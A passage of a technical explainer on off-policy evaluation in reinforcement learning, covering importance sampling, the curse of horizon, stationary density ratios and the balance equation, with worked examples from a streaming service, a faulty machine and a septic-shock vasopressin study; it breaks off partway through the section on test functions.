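# Off-policy evaluation with stationary density ratios: estimating a policy's long-run reward before deployment

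## Judging a new policy from records of an old one

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a new decision rule would earn, using only records collected while a different rule was in use. It is needed when someone has built a new controller, treatment rule or recommender, but testing it could do harm and only a log of the old one is available. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, and build on an older statistical technique for learning about one distribution from samples of another.

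Patients in septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, receive the drug norepinephrine first, and doctors have little guidance on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin. They then examined the rule on the records of 10,217 other patients from 227 US hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% who actually received it. No clinician in the study was following the rule, so all the evidence for it comes from patients whose clinicians used their own judgement.

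Chemical plant operators often have plenty of historical data, but trying an untested policy on a running plant is risky and expensive, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). Firms that run recommenders can experiment more freely, but *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) notes that live experiments can still be costly and can make the service worse for the people in them, so firms first score candidate policies on historical data.

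### States, actions and value

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state s, the decision maker takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the system moves to a next state s′. Each such step is called a transition. In the vasopressin study, a step lasts an hour. The state consists of measurements such as blood pressure, lactate and the current norepinephrine dose, and the action is whether to start vasopressin. The reward combines changes in several of those measurements with a penalty for death. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of each next state, the expected reward R(s,a), and a distribution p0 over starting states.

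The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what the analyst includes in the state. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, appraise the vasopressin study for clinicians and note that the study's 14 current measurements leave out trends, earlier treatment decisions and whether the patient had the right antibiotics. Two patients who need different care can therefore appear to be in the same state.

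A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The target policy π is the new policy to be evaluated, which nobody has run. The behaviour policy b is the one that generated the data. It need not be a single rule. A hospital log, for example, records the decisions of many doctors, and *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) handles data from several behaviour policies, all of which may be unknown to the analyst. The logged data are a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′), and no more can be collected.

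The quantity to estimate is the value of the target policy:

ρ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The expectation E is over starting states from p0, actions from π, and the system's own randomness. The discount γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the main setting in the vasopressin study, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the factor 1 − γ in front lets ρ(π) be read as reward per step. At γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1 instead of the 100 it would have without the factor.

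Some papers use the long-run average reward instead of the discounted value, taking the mean of r₀, r₁, … as the number of steps goes to infinity. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) defines both. In a process that keeps mixing among all its states, the long-run average is the same wherever the process begins, but the discounted value depends on the starting distribution p0 and on what happens early. The discounted value therefore suits the treatment of a patient whose first hours matter, while the average may suit a plant that runs for years. The symbol ρ(π) stands for the discounted value.

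A second function describes the same rewards from a closer vantage point. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Averaging it over starting states and over the actions of π in those states, then multiplying by (1 − γ), gives ρ(π). The Q-function also satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′,π) ]

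where Q^π(s′,π) means the average of Q^π(s′,a′) over the actions a′ that π would take in s′. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the situation it leads to.

### Why the average logged reward misleads

The simplest way to use a log is to average its rewards, which gives a fair description of how b performed. A/B tests, which give each of two groups of users a different algorithm, usually estimate performance with this average because each group's data come from the algorithm being evaluated.

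For a policy that has not run, the average logged reward mixes actions in the wrong proportions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that a log contains only the reward of the action taken, so there is no recorded reward where the new policy would have acted differently. The resulting error can be consistently in one direction. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that scores on ordinary production logs underestimate a new model whenever it disagrees with the old one about which picture to show for a film. When decisions are made in sequence, the estimate is further distorted because the old policy b also determined which states came up. For example, starting vasopressin early would lead to patient conditions that are rare in the records of doctors who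 start it late.

### Four ways to find the value of a policy

Running the new policy in a live trial measures its long-run reward, ρ(π), directly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of robot evaluation, ranks tests on real robots as the most trustworthy but also describes them as notoriously slow and expensive. When a policy treats patients or controls a chemical reactor, the possible harm is a bigger objection than the expense. Where a trial is possible, its accuracy is hard to match. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes estimates from old logs as safer but generally far less accurate.

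A good simulator allows any number of harmless trials of a new policy, and simulators for robots have become very good. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) runs robot policies inside a learned video model, and its scores correlate with real-world results at r = 0.989. But such agreement depends on which policies are compared. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model, and a new policy is rather likely to reach new states. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that an accurate simulator of a patient's biology or a student's psychology is hard to build in the first place. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of blood-pressure control during surgery,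 had no simulator and reweighted the records instead.

**Fitting a Q-function.** *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation, which turns the Bellman equation into a series of ordinary regressions. The analyst chooses a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, and starts from any member Q₀. Each logged transition gets a target y = r + γQ₀(s′,π), which is the logged reward plus the discounted current estimate of what π would earn from the next state onwards. The analyst then fits a function Q₁ from the class to predict y from (s,a), recomputes the targets with Q₁, and repeats for K rounds. The estimate of π's value is the average of the last function over starting states and π's actions there, multiplied by (1 − γ). The analyst never needs to know b. If every regression were exact, each round would reduce the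 largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with infinite data and realizability, meaning that the function class contains the true Q-function. Suppose there are two states with one action each and no rewards, so the true Q-function is zero everywhere. Both states lead to state 2, and each supplies half the data. The class consists of functions with value θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2, which includes the true Q-function at θ = 0. In each round the regression target is 2γθ in both states, but the only function in the class with equal values in the two states is zero. The least-squares fit therefore multiplies θ by 6γ/5. With γ = 0.95 that factor is 1.14, so the estimates grow without limit from any nonzero start. The usual way to rule this out is to assume completeness, which means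 that the class also contains every target function the iteration can produce from its members. Enlarging the class does not reliably help, because each added function produces a new target that the class may lack. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) is among the newer papers that look for ways to avoid the completeness requirement.

**Reweighting the data.** The remaining option keeps the logged rewards but weights each record so that the weighted log resembles what the target policy π would have produced. It needs no model of the reward. It fails when the log contains nothing resembling π's behavior, and its estimates become erratic when a few records carry most of the weight.

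All four methods evaluate a fixed policy. Finding a good policy from the same kind of data is a different task, called offline reinforcement learning. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning method, differs from fitted Q-evaluation in one line of the algorithm. Its target uses the best action in the next state according to the current estimate, while evaluation uses the action of π. Searching for the best action tends to pick out actions whose estimates are too high by chance, especially those with little data, and these errors carry over into the next iteration. Evaluation involves no such search, as long as the data used for scoring played no part in choosing the policy. For this reason, Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule on one group of patients and assessed it on another.

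### Reweighting a single decision

This reweighting is called importance sampling, and it is easiest to understand when no decision affects later ones. Suppose a streaming service can show either a documentary or a comedy in one slot on its home page. The old policy b shows the comedy on 20% of visits, and the new policy π would show it on 90%. The reward is 1 if the visitor plays the film and 0 otherwise. The log covers 1,000 visits.

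| | Visits in log | Plays in log | b | π | Ratio π/b | Weighted plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 10 |
| Comedy | 200 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 270 |

The plain average is 140 plays in 1,000 visits, or 0.14. The weighted estimate multiplies each play by its ratio, which is 0.125 for a documentary and 4.5 for a comedy. The weighted total is 280, so the estimate for π is 0.28. Calculating directly gives the same total, because in 1,000 visits π would show the comedy 900 times, with a play on 30% of them, and the documentary 100 times, with a play on 10%.

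The number π/b is a density ratio. It states how many times more common an event is under the target policy than in the data. When visitors differ, the ratio depends on the visitor's circumstances s as well, and the estimate from n records is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / b(aᵢ|sᵢ) ] · rᵢ

The estimate is correct on average because b cancels. An action appears in the log with probability b(a|s) and is counted π(a|s)/b(a|s) times, so its expected contribution is proportional to π(a|s). The cancellation requires b(a|s) to be above zero wherever π(a|s) is. Industrial controllers often violate this condition because most are deterministic, taking one fixed action in each state. If π prescribes a different action in a state, every record from that state gets weight zero.

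A method that is right on average can still be far off on any one log. In the example, 270 of the 280 weighted plays come from 60 real ones, so a small chance variation among the 200 comedy visits changes the estimate considerably. The standard error is about 0.034, compared with 0.014 for a live test of π on 1,000 visits, and the log would need to be five to six times as long to match the test. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which usually reduces the variance but adds a small bias. Kalimouttou and colleagues used it on sequences of hourly decisions covering up to 120 hours from the onset of shock. They estimated that their rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52.

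For a single decision, the alternative to using ratios is to fit a model of the reward and average its predictions over the actions of π. According to Dudík and colleagues, a reward model gives steadier estimates, but they can be biased because the model is usually fitted without regard to π and may be accurate mainly for actions that π would seldom take. Ratios avoid that bias but give estimates with higher variance, which grows as π differs more from b.

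The variance depends heavily on how the log was designed. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a target policy that recommends only the ten best. A thousand records from a logging policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave the same accuracy as 100,000 records from one that recommended at random. They also prove that a log tailored to a known target policy and known reward rates can yield a smaller error than running the target policy itself. Few existing logs are designed this way. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues compromise by showing randomly chosen artwork to a small share of traffic, storing the exact probability of each choice, and using only these records for evaluation. They consider the exact probabilities the most important factor in producing offline scores that track live results, but they still run A/B tests on the candidates.

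Single-decision methods assume that an action's effects end with its reward. That may be close enough to true for artwork on a home page, although *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists the influence of recommendations on users' later behaviour among the things that offline evaluation commonly neglects. The assumption is false in septic shock, where vasopressin given in the fourth hour changes the patient's blood pressure in the fifth, and therefore the state in which the clinician makes the next decision. The ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) corrects the mix of actions within each state but not the mix of states, which still reflects b. Multiplying the ratios of successive steps would correct both, but the resulting weights can grow exponentially with the length of the record.

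## From weighting whole trajectories to weighting visits

A machine has two states, Normal and Fault, and starts in Normal. In Normal, the operator can run it carefully, which gives a reward of 1 per step and never causes a fault, or fast, which gives a reward of 2 but sends the machine into Fault with probability 0.2. Each step in Fault gives a reward of −10, after which the machine returns to Normal with probability 0.5. The operator has no choice of action in Fault. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The old policy b runs the machine fast in 10% of its Normal steps, and the new policy π would do so in 50%.

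A log made under b contains too few fast steps to represent π, and therefore too few Faults. An analyst can correct both shortages by reweighting either each whole recorded run or each visit to a state.

### Trajectory importance sampling

A trajectory is a whole recorded sequence s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, … up to some last step T. Under the target policy, its states and actions have probability

p0(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

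and under the behaviour policy they have the same product with b in place of π. Dividing the first by the second cancels the start and transition probabilities, which leaves the trajectory weight:

W₀:T = [π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] · … · [π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)]

In the machine example, each careful step multiplies this product by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, each fast step by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each step in Fault by 1. The analyst needs to know how often each policy picks each action but not how often the machine breaks down.

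Trajectory-wise importance sampling multiplies the discounted reward of each of m recorded runs by the run's weight and averages the results:

(1/m) · Σᵢ W₀:T · (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

where the weight and the rewards are those of run i. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, improved on it with the observation that a reward cannot depend on decisions made after it. Their step-wise (or per-decision) version gives each reward only the ratios up to its own step:

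(1/m) · Σᵢ (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ W₀:t rₜ

Both versions are right on average for the rewards up to step T, because the ratios the second omits have mean 1 under b. Neither requires the Markov assumption if the analyst knows the probabilities with which b chose its actions.

### The curse of horizon

Trajectory weights average 1 at every length, so their variance is their second moment, E[W²], minus 1. Adding a step multiplies the weight by one more action ratio. In state s, the mean square of that ratio is

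M(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)² / b(a|s)

and so E[W²₀:t] = E[W²₀:t₋₁ · M(sₜ)]. M(s) equals 1 where the two policies agree and exceeds 1 everywhere else. In Normal it is 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 ≈ 2.78, and after 20 decisions in Normal the second moment has reached 2.78²⁰, or about 7.5 × 10⁸.

Smaller differences between policies also compound. Suppose the old policy chooses between two treatments with a fair coin, and a record holds 120 hourly decisions, the longest span in the vasopressin study. If the new policy picks the first treatment 60% of the time, the second moment of the trajectory's weight is about 111. At 70%, it is about 54 million.

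This variance comes from a few rare runs. Over 20 Normal decisions, b makes two fast choices on average, and a run with two has a weight of about 0.0006. Nearly 99% of runs have weights below 1. The new policy would make ten fast choices on average. A run with ten would have a weight of about 27,000, but b produces such a run only about once in 155,000. A log of a few thousand runs will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate will depend on the handful of runs with the most fast choices.

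Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, explain the pattern through the logarithm of the weight, which is a sum of one term per step. If the steps are independent, this sum is approximately normal, so the weight is approximately log-normal and its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove for a broad class of Markov processes that as a run gets longer, its weight shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though the mean weight stays at 1. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey the same growth in molecular simulation and other fields that reweight one process to learn about another.

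Step-wise weighting helps with early rewards, but the weight on a reward at step t is still a product of t + 1 ratios. Discounting makes late rewards matter less, but often not by enough. In the machine example, discounting multiplies a reward's variance contribution by 0.9² = 0.81 per step of delay, while each Normal decision multiplies it by 2.78, so the contribution grows by a factor of 2.25 with each step that has a Normal decision. Cutting the records short limits the weights but drops later rewards. A cut after 20 steps discards 12% of the total discount weight.

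No estimator avoids this problem without further assumptions. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that if the rules of the process may change from step to step, evaluation over an unlimited horizon is feasible only when the two policies are sufficiently similar relative to the discount. If they are less similar, no amount of data is enough to evaluate some processes.

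### Two policies on a circle

Liu and colleagues, who named the curse of horizon, illustrate how to avoid it with an example in which an odd number of states are arranged on a circle. At each step the decision maker moves one place clockwise, for a reward of 1, or one place counterclockwise, for a reward of 0. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with some fixed probability, and the target policy moves counterclockwise with that same probability. The goal is to estimate the target policy's long-run average reward.

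If the probability is 0.8, a clockwise move has the ratio 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a counterclockwise move has the ratio 0.8/0.2 = 4. The mean square of one ratio is 3.25, so the mean square of the trajectory weight after 20 steps is 3.25²⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁰. Liu and colleagues prove that the error of weighted importance sampling on the circle also grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

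But the two policies are mirror images, and in the long run they spend the same share of time as each other in any given state. The log therefore already has the right mix of states, and only the mix of actions needs correcting. Weighting each reward by the probability ratio of its own action gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2, which is the target policy's true average reward. The second moment of these weights is 3.25, regardless of the log's length.

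The long products add needless variation here because they give different weights to visits that differ only in the route taken. On the circle, the next reward depends on the current action and not on the route. The circle is an unusually convenient example because the two policies have the same state distribution. When the distributions differ, as they do for the machine, the weights need another factor to correct the mix of states.

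### Occupancy

The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1, so occupancy is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Summing it over actions gives the state occupancy, d^π(s).

Under the new policy, the machine's chance of being in Fault is 0 at the start, 0.1 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.156 after three, and it approaches 1/6. Averaging these chances with the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ gives Fault's share, d^π(Fault) = 0.1406. The same calculation for the old policy gives 0.0317.

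Occupancy contains everything about a policy's behaviour that its value depends on. The value is a discounted sum over time of expected rewards, and each expected reward is a sum over state-action pairs. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives

ρ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d^π(s,a) · R(s,a)

The new policy earns 1.5 per Normal step on average and loses 10 per Fault step, so its value is 0.8594 × 1.5 − 0.1406 × 10 = −0.117. The old policy earns 1.1 per Normal step and has a value of 0.748. Replacing the old policy with the new one would make a profitable machine lose money.

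### The stationary density ratio

Let d^D be the distribution of state-action pairs in the logged data. The stationary density ratio compares the target policy's occupancy with it:

w(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

Multiplying and dividing by d^D in the formula for the value gives

ρ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d^D(s,a) · [d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a)] · R(s,a) = E[ w(s,a) · r ]

where the expectation is over the logged data. The estimate from n logged transitions is therefore the average of w(sᵢ,aᵢ) · rᵢ. It has the same form as importance sampling for a single decision, with occupancies in place of action probabilities. The division requires the log to cover every pair that π would visit.

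The ratio splits into two factors:

w(s,a) = [d^π(s)/d^D(s)] · [π(a|s)/b(a|s)]

The state ratio corrects how often each state comes up, and the action ratio corrects how often each action is chosen in that state. If several policies produced the log, b(a|s) is the share of action a among all records from state s. An analyst who knows b can compute the action ratio directly, but the state ratio depends on the transition probabilities and has to be estimated from the data.

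For the machine, suppose the log follows the old policy's own occupancy.

| | Share of log | Share under π | State ratio | Action ratio | w | Reward | Contribution to ρ(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, careful | 0.8715 | 0.4297 | 0.8875 | 0.556 | 0.493 | 1 | 0.430 |
| Normal, fast | 0.0968 | 0.4297 | 0.8875 | 5 | 4.4375 | 2 | 0.859 |
| Fault | 0.0317 | 0.1406 | 4.4375 | 1 | 4.4375 | −10 | −1.406 |

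The contributions add up to −0.117, the true value. Fast steps and Faults have the same ratio because every Fault follows from a fast step, so running fast more often raises both in the same proportion.

An analyst who corrected only the actions would set the state ratio to 1 everywhere and get an estimate of 0.9683 × 1.5 − 0.0317 × 10 = 1.136. This is well above the old policy's 0.748, so the analyst would recommend the new policy. The estimate includes the extra income from running fast but still uses the old policy's low breakdown rate.

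### What "stationary" means

In the average-reward case, the occupancy is the long-run share of time spent in each state. It is stationary in the usual sense, because if the state has this distribution at one step, it also has it at the next. Under the new policy, the machine spends 1/6 of its time in Fault in the long run, and the average reward is −0.417. The discounted value is higher, at −0.117, because the machine starts in Normal and discounting gives the early steps more weight.

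With γ below 1, the distribution of states may change at every step of the actual process, and the occupancy averages these distributions. Liu and colleagues point out that the occupancy is also the stationary distribution of a modified process, which at each step continues as usual with probability γ and restarts from a newly drawn starting state with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the modified process restarts every ten steps on average.

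The denominator d^D, by contrast, describes the data as they are. Kallus and Uehara divide a discounted occupancy by an undiscounted one, which suits a log taken from a long uninterrupted run. If the machine's log came from such a run, Faults would make up 3.85% of it instead of 3.17%. The state ratios would be 0.894 and 3.66, and the estimate would be the same. An analyst who uses the discounted version of the log has to weight the record at step t by γᵗ. Using the ratios from one version with the records from the other would bias the estimate.

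### What one ratio can answer

The ratio depends on the target policy, the transition probabilities and the data, but not on the rewards. As *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, one estimate of the ratio can therefore be used to evaluate several rewards. If repairs became cheaper and a step in Fault cost 5, the weights in the table would give the new policy a value of 0.586 without further estimation, whereas a Q-function would need refitting.

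Some questions require whole trajectories. Chen and colleagues describe the stationary ratio as a retreat from the trajectory ratio, which can be used to estimate any quantity that depends on a sequence. The stationary ratio gives the expected value of anything that adds up over steps, such as cost or time in Fault, but not the probability that the machine breaks down within its first ten steps or the expected time to the first breakdown. A hospital would face the same limit if it wanted to know an individual patient's chance of a very bad course.

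### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses the cost of unequal weights as the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For weights that average 1, the effective sample size is approximately n divided by the weights' second moment. In the machine example, the second moment of w is 2.74, so 1,000 independent records count as about 365. For trajectory weights over 20 Normal decisions, the second moment is 7.5 × 10⁸, so a billion recorded runs would count as about 1.3.

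In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) show that the second moment E[w²] equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they coincide. They also prove that, if the estimated occupancies are accurate enough, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times E[w²]/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories.

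Effective sample size is still a rule of thumb, because it ignores the rewards. The machine's heavily weighted records include the Faults, which also have by far the largest rewards in absolute terms. When the rewards are included, independent records from the log are worth only about 23% of the same number from the new policy. The ratio can also be very large, and *Bellman Calibration* cautions that it may vary widely in regions poorly represented in the data, even though it avoids multiplying ratios over time.

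### The ratio as an average of trajectory weights

The connection between the two kinds of weight is simplest at a fixed step. The machine can end up in Fault at step 2 by three routes.

| Route to Fault at step 2 | Probability under b | Trajectory weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast step, breakdown, no repair | 0.0100 | 5 |
| Careful step, then fast step and breakdown | 0.0180 | 2.78 |
| Fast step without breakdown, then fast step and breakdown | 0.0016 | 25 |

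Trajectory importance sampling multiplies the same loss of 10 by 5, 2.78 or 25, depending on the route. If we average these three multipliers, weighting each route by how often the old policy b takes it, we get 0.14/0.0296 = 4.73. This is the new policy's chance of being in Fault at step 2 divided by the old policy's.

The same holds for every state, action and step:

E[ W₀:t | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ] = Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π) / Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under b)

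This follows from summing over all the routes that lead to the pair (s,a) at step t. Multiplying each route's probability under b by its trajectory weight gives its probability under π. The sum of these products is the probability that π reaches the pair at step t, and dividing it by the probability that b does gives the conditional average of the trajectory weight. When the log follows b's discounted occupancy, the stationary ratio also averages these per-step ratios over time.

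By the law of total variance, the variance of a weighted reward is the variance of its conditional average given the state, action and reward, plus the average variance that remains among records that share all three. Averaging over routes removes the second part and leaves the mean unchanged. Liu and colleagues use this argument, known as Rao-Blackwellization, to explain why weighting visits should work better than weighting trajectories.

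The argument depends on the Markov assumption. If the route to a state affected the reward, records with the same current state and action would no longer be interchangeable, and averaging their weights would introduce a bias. Including the entire history in the state would restore the assumption, but each state could then be reached by only one route. There would be nothing to average over, and the state ratio would again be a product of action ratios. Xie and colleagues study an estimator that weights by the state distribution at each step, and prove a bound on its squared error that grows with the cube of the horizon. They also cite an earlier result that no estimator can avoid exponential growth when the state is the whole history.

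Kallus and Uehara measure how much each assumption helps by deriving the lowest error achievable under it with N recorded trajectories of T steps each.

| Assumption about the process | Ratio that has to stay under control | Best possible squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules may depend on the whole history | Product of action ratios up to step t | In proportion to 1/N |
| Markov, but rules may change over time | Ratio of state-action probabilities at step t | In proportion to 1/N |
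| Markov, with the same rules at every step | Stationary density ratio | In proportion to 1/(NT) |

In the first two cases, the ratio must grow more slowly than γ⁻ᵗ. In the third case, the ratio only has to be bounded, but the process must keep mixing among its states. Every step then adds evidence, so a single long trajectory can be enough.

### Why lower variance is not guaranteed

The variance argument applies to each weighted reward separately, but the estimate is a sum of weighted rewards. The variance of a sum also includes the covariances between its terms, and averaging the weights can increase these.

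In a two-step example, a policy makes its only decision at the first step, choosing A, which earns 0, or B, which earns 1. The second step earns 1 either way. The old policy chooses A half the time and the new one 60% of the time, so the ratios of new to old probability are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Without discounting, the new policy's expected total reward is 1.4.

Trajectory weighting gives 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 for a run with A and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for a run with B. These estimates have a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.04. At the second step both policies are certain to be in the same state, so its visit ratio is 1. Weighting visits therefore gives 0 + 1 = 1 for a run with A and 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 for a run with B. The mean is still 1.4, but the variance is 0.16, four times as large. The variance rises because the second term is now constant, whereas under trajectory weighting it was lower when the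 first term was higher, which cancelled much of the first term's variation.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct two-step processes in which this happens and calculate the variances exactly. In one, the variance is 0.230 for trajectory-wise weighting, 0.269 for step-wise weighting and 0.320 for visit weighting, the reverse of the order the averaging argument suggests. In another, step-wise weighting has the lowest variance. The calculations use exact visit ratios, so none of the variance comes from estimating them.

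They also show that weighting visits has no more variance than step-wise weighting if, for every pair of steps, the covariance of the weighted rewards is at least as large with trajectory weights as with visit ratios. This condition is plausible for long records of a process that mixes well, in which visits far apart in time are nearly independent.

Over long horizons, weighting visits usually gives lower variance than weighting whole trajectories. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that, under fairly general conditions, the variance of trajectory-wise weighting grows exponentially with the number of steps T. With visit ratios, the variance grows at most in proportion to T² if the state and action ratios are bounded and a further continuity condition holds. This bound is for the estimate of total reward, so the variance of the estimated reward per step stays bounded.

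It does not necessarily shrink, though. In another of their examples, a single initial choice sends the process down one of two separate chains of states. Each step earns 1 on the first chain and 0 on the second. The old policy picks the chains equally often and the new one always picks the first, so every visit has a ratio of 2 on the first chain and 0 on the second. A run of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 visits but only one independent piece of evidence, so an effective sample size calculated from the individual visits would greatly overstate the precision.

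Since neither kind of weight is always better, some researchers look for a compromise. *SOPE* (2021) treats trajectory weighting and visit weighting as the ends of a spectrum, with other estimators in between. A practical advantage of trajectory weights is that an analyst who knows both policies can calculate them exactly. The state ratio has to be inferred from the recorded transitions between states, and errors in it carry over into the estimate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that if the ratios have a mean squared error of ε, the bound on the squared error of the total reward grows from order T² to order T²(1 + ε).

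## The balance equation that determines the density ratio

Ordinary methods for estimating a density ratio need samples from both distributions. One such method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart and converts its predicted odds into a ratio. Off-policy evaluation has only the logged samples, because nobody has run the target policy. Liu and colleagues replace the missing samples with a condition that the target policy's occupancy must satisfy, and check it on the logged transitions.

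### Flow into a state

Every visit to a state is either the start of a run or the result of a transition from the previous step. Separating the first step from the rest of the sum that defines the occupancy gives the balance equation:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) · p0(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ d^π(s) · π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

The left side is the occupancy of s′, and the right side is the flow into s′ from new starts and from transitions out of previously visited states. Each state has one such equation. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, the occupancy is the only solution to these equations.

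The machine never starts in Fault. Under the new policy, it moves there from Normal with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and stays there with probability 0.5. The flow into Fault is therefore 0.9 × (0.8594 × 0.1 + 0.1406 × 0.5) = 0.1406, which equals Fault's share of the new policy's occupancy. The old policy's shares do not balance under the new policy. They give a flow into Fault of 0.9 × (0.9683 × 0.1 + 0.0317 × 0.5) = 0.1014, but Fault's share under the old policy is only 0.0317.

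### The same equation in terms of the ratio

The transition probabilities P are unknown, but the log contains transitions that follow them. Let u(s) = d^π(s)/d^D(s) be the state ratio, so that w(s,a) = u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s). Replacing d^π(s) with d^D(s) · u(s), and multiplying and dividing by b, gives

d^D(s′) · u(s′) = (1 − γ) · p0(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ [d^D(s) · b(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)] · u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s)

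The product in square brackets is the share of logged transitions that go from s to s′ by action a. The analyst can count these transitions, so the equation no longer contains anything that can be learned only by running the target policy.

In the machine's log, fast steps that end in a breakdown make up 0.0194 of the records and have an action ratio of 5. Fault steps without a repair make up 0.0158 and have an action ratio of 1. The equation for Fault is then

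0.0317 · u(Fault) = 0.9 · [0.0194 · 5 · u(Normal) + 0.0158 · u(Fault)]

which gives u(Fault) = 5 · u(Normal). Adding up the equations for all states shows that the ratio must average 1 over the log, and this fixes the two values at 0.8875 and 4.4375. These are the state ratios that came from dividing the true occupancies, but this calculation used only the log, the start distribution and the two policies.

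The analyst can solve the equations directly when there are only two states. If the state is continuous, such as a patient's blood pressure and lactate, there are infinitely many equations and hardly any state occurs twice in the data. The analyst must then choose u from a class of functions, such as neural networks, and measure how badly each candidate violates the balance equation.

### Why the condition runs backwards in time

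The difficulty is easiest to see in the average-reward case, where γ = 1 and the log comes from one long run of b. Dividing the equation by d^D(s′) turns it into a conditional average:

u(s′) = E[ u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) | the next state is s′ ]

The expectation fixes the next state s′ and averages over the state-action pairs that led to it, so it runs backwards in time.

In a long run under the old policy, half of the steps that end in Fault are fast steps from Normal, and the other half are Fault steps without a repair. The long-run state ratios are 0.867 for Normal and 4.333 for Fault. The fast steps have a value of 0.867 × 5 = 4.333 and the Fault steps have a value of 4.333 × 1 = 4.333. Their average equals the ratio for Fault, as the equation requires.

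For a single record, define the mismatch

Δ = u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) − u(s′)

With the true ratio, Δ averages zero for each next state but can be nonzero in individual records. Among steps that end in Normal, Δ is −0.39 for a careful step and 3.47 for a fast step or a repair. These average out to zero because careful steps are nine times as common as the other two together. If the analyst minimised the average of Δ², this variation would count against the true ratio. The analyst should instead minimise the square of the average Δ for each next state. As Liu and colleagues note, a log usually contains only one predecessor for any given next state, which is not enough to estimate that average.

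### Test functions

Their solution is to multiply each mismatch by a function f of the next state and average over the whole log:

L(u,f) = E[ Δ · f(s′) ]

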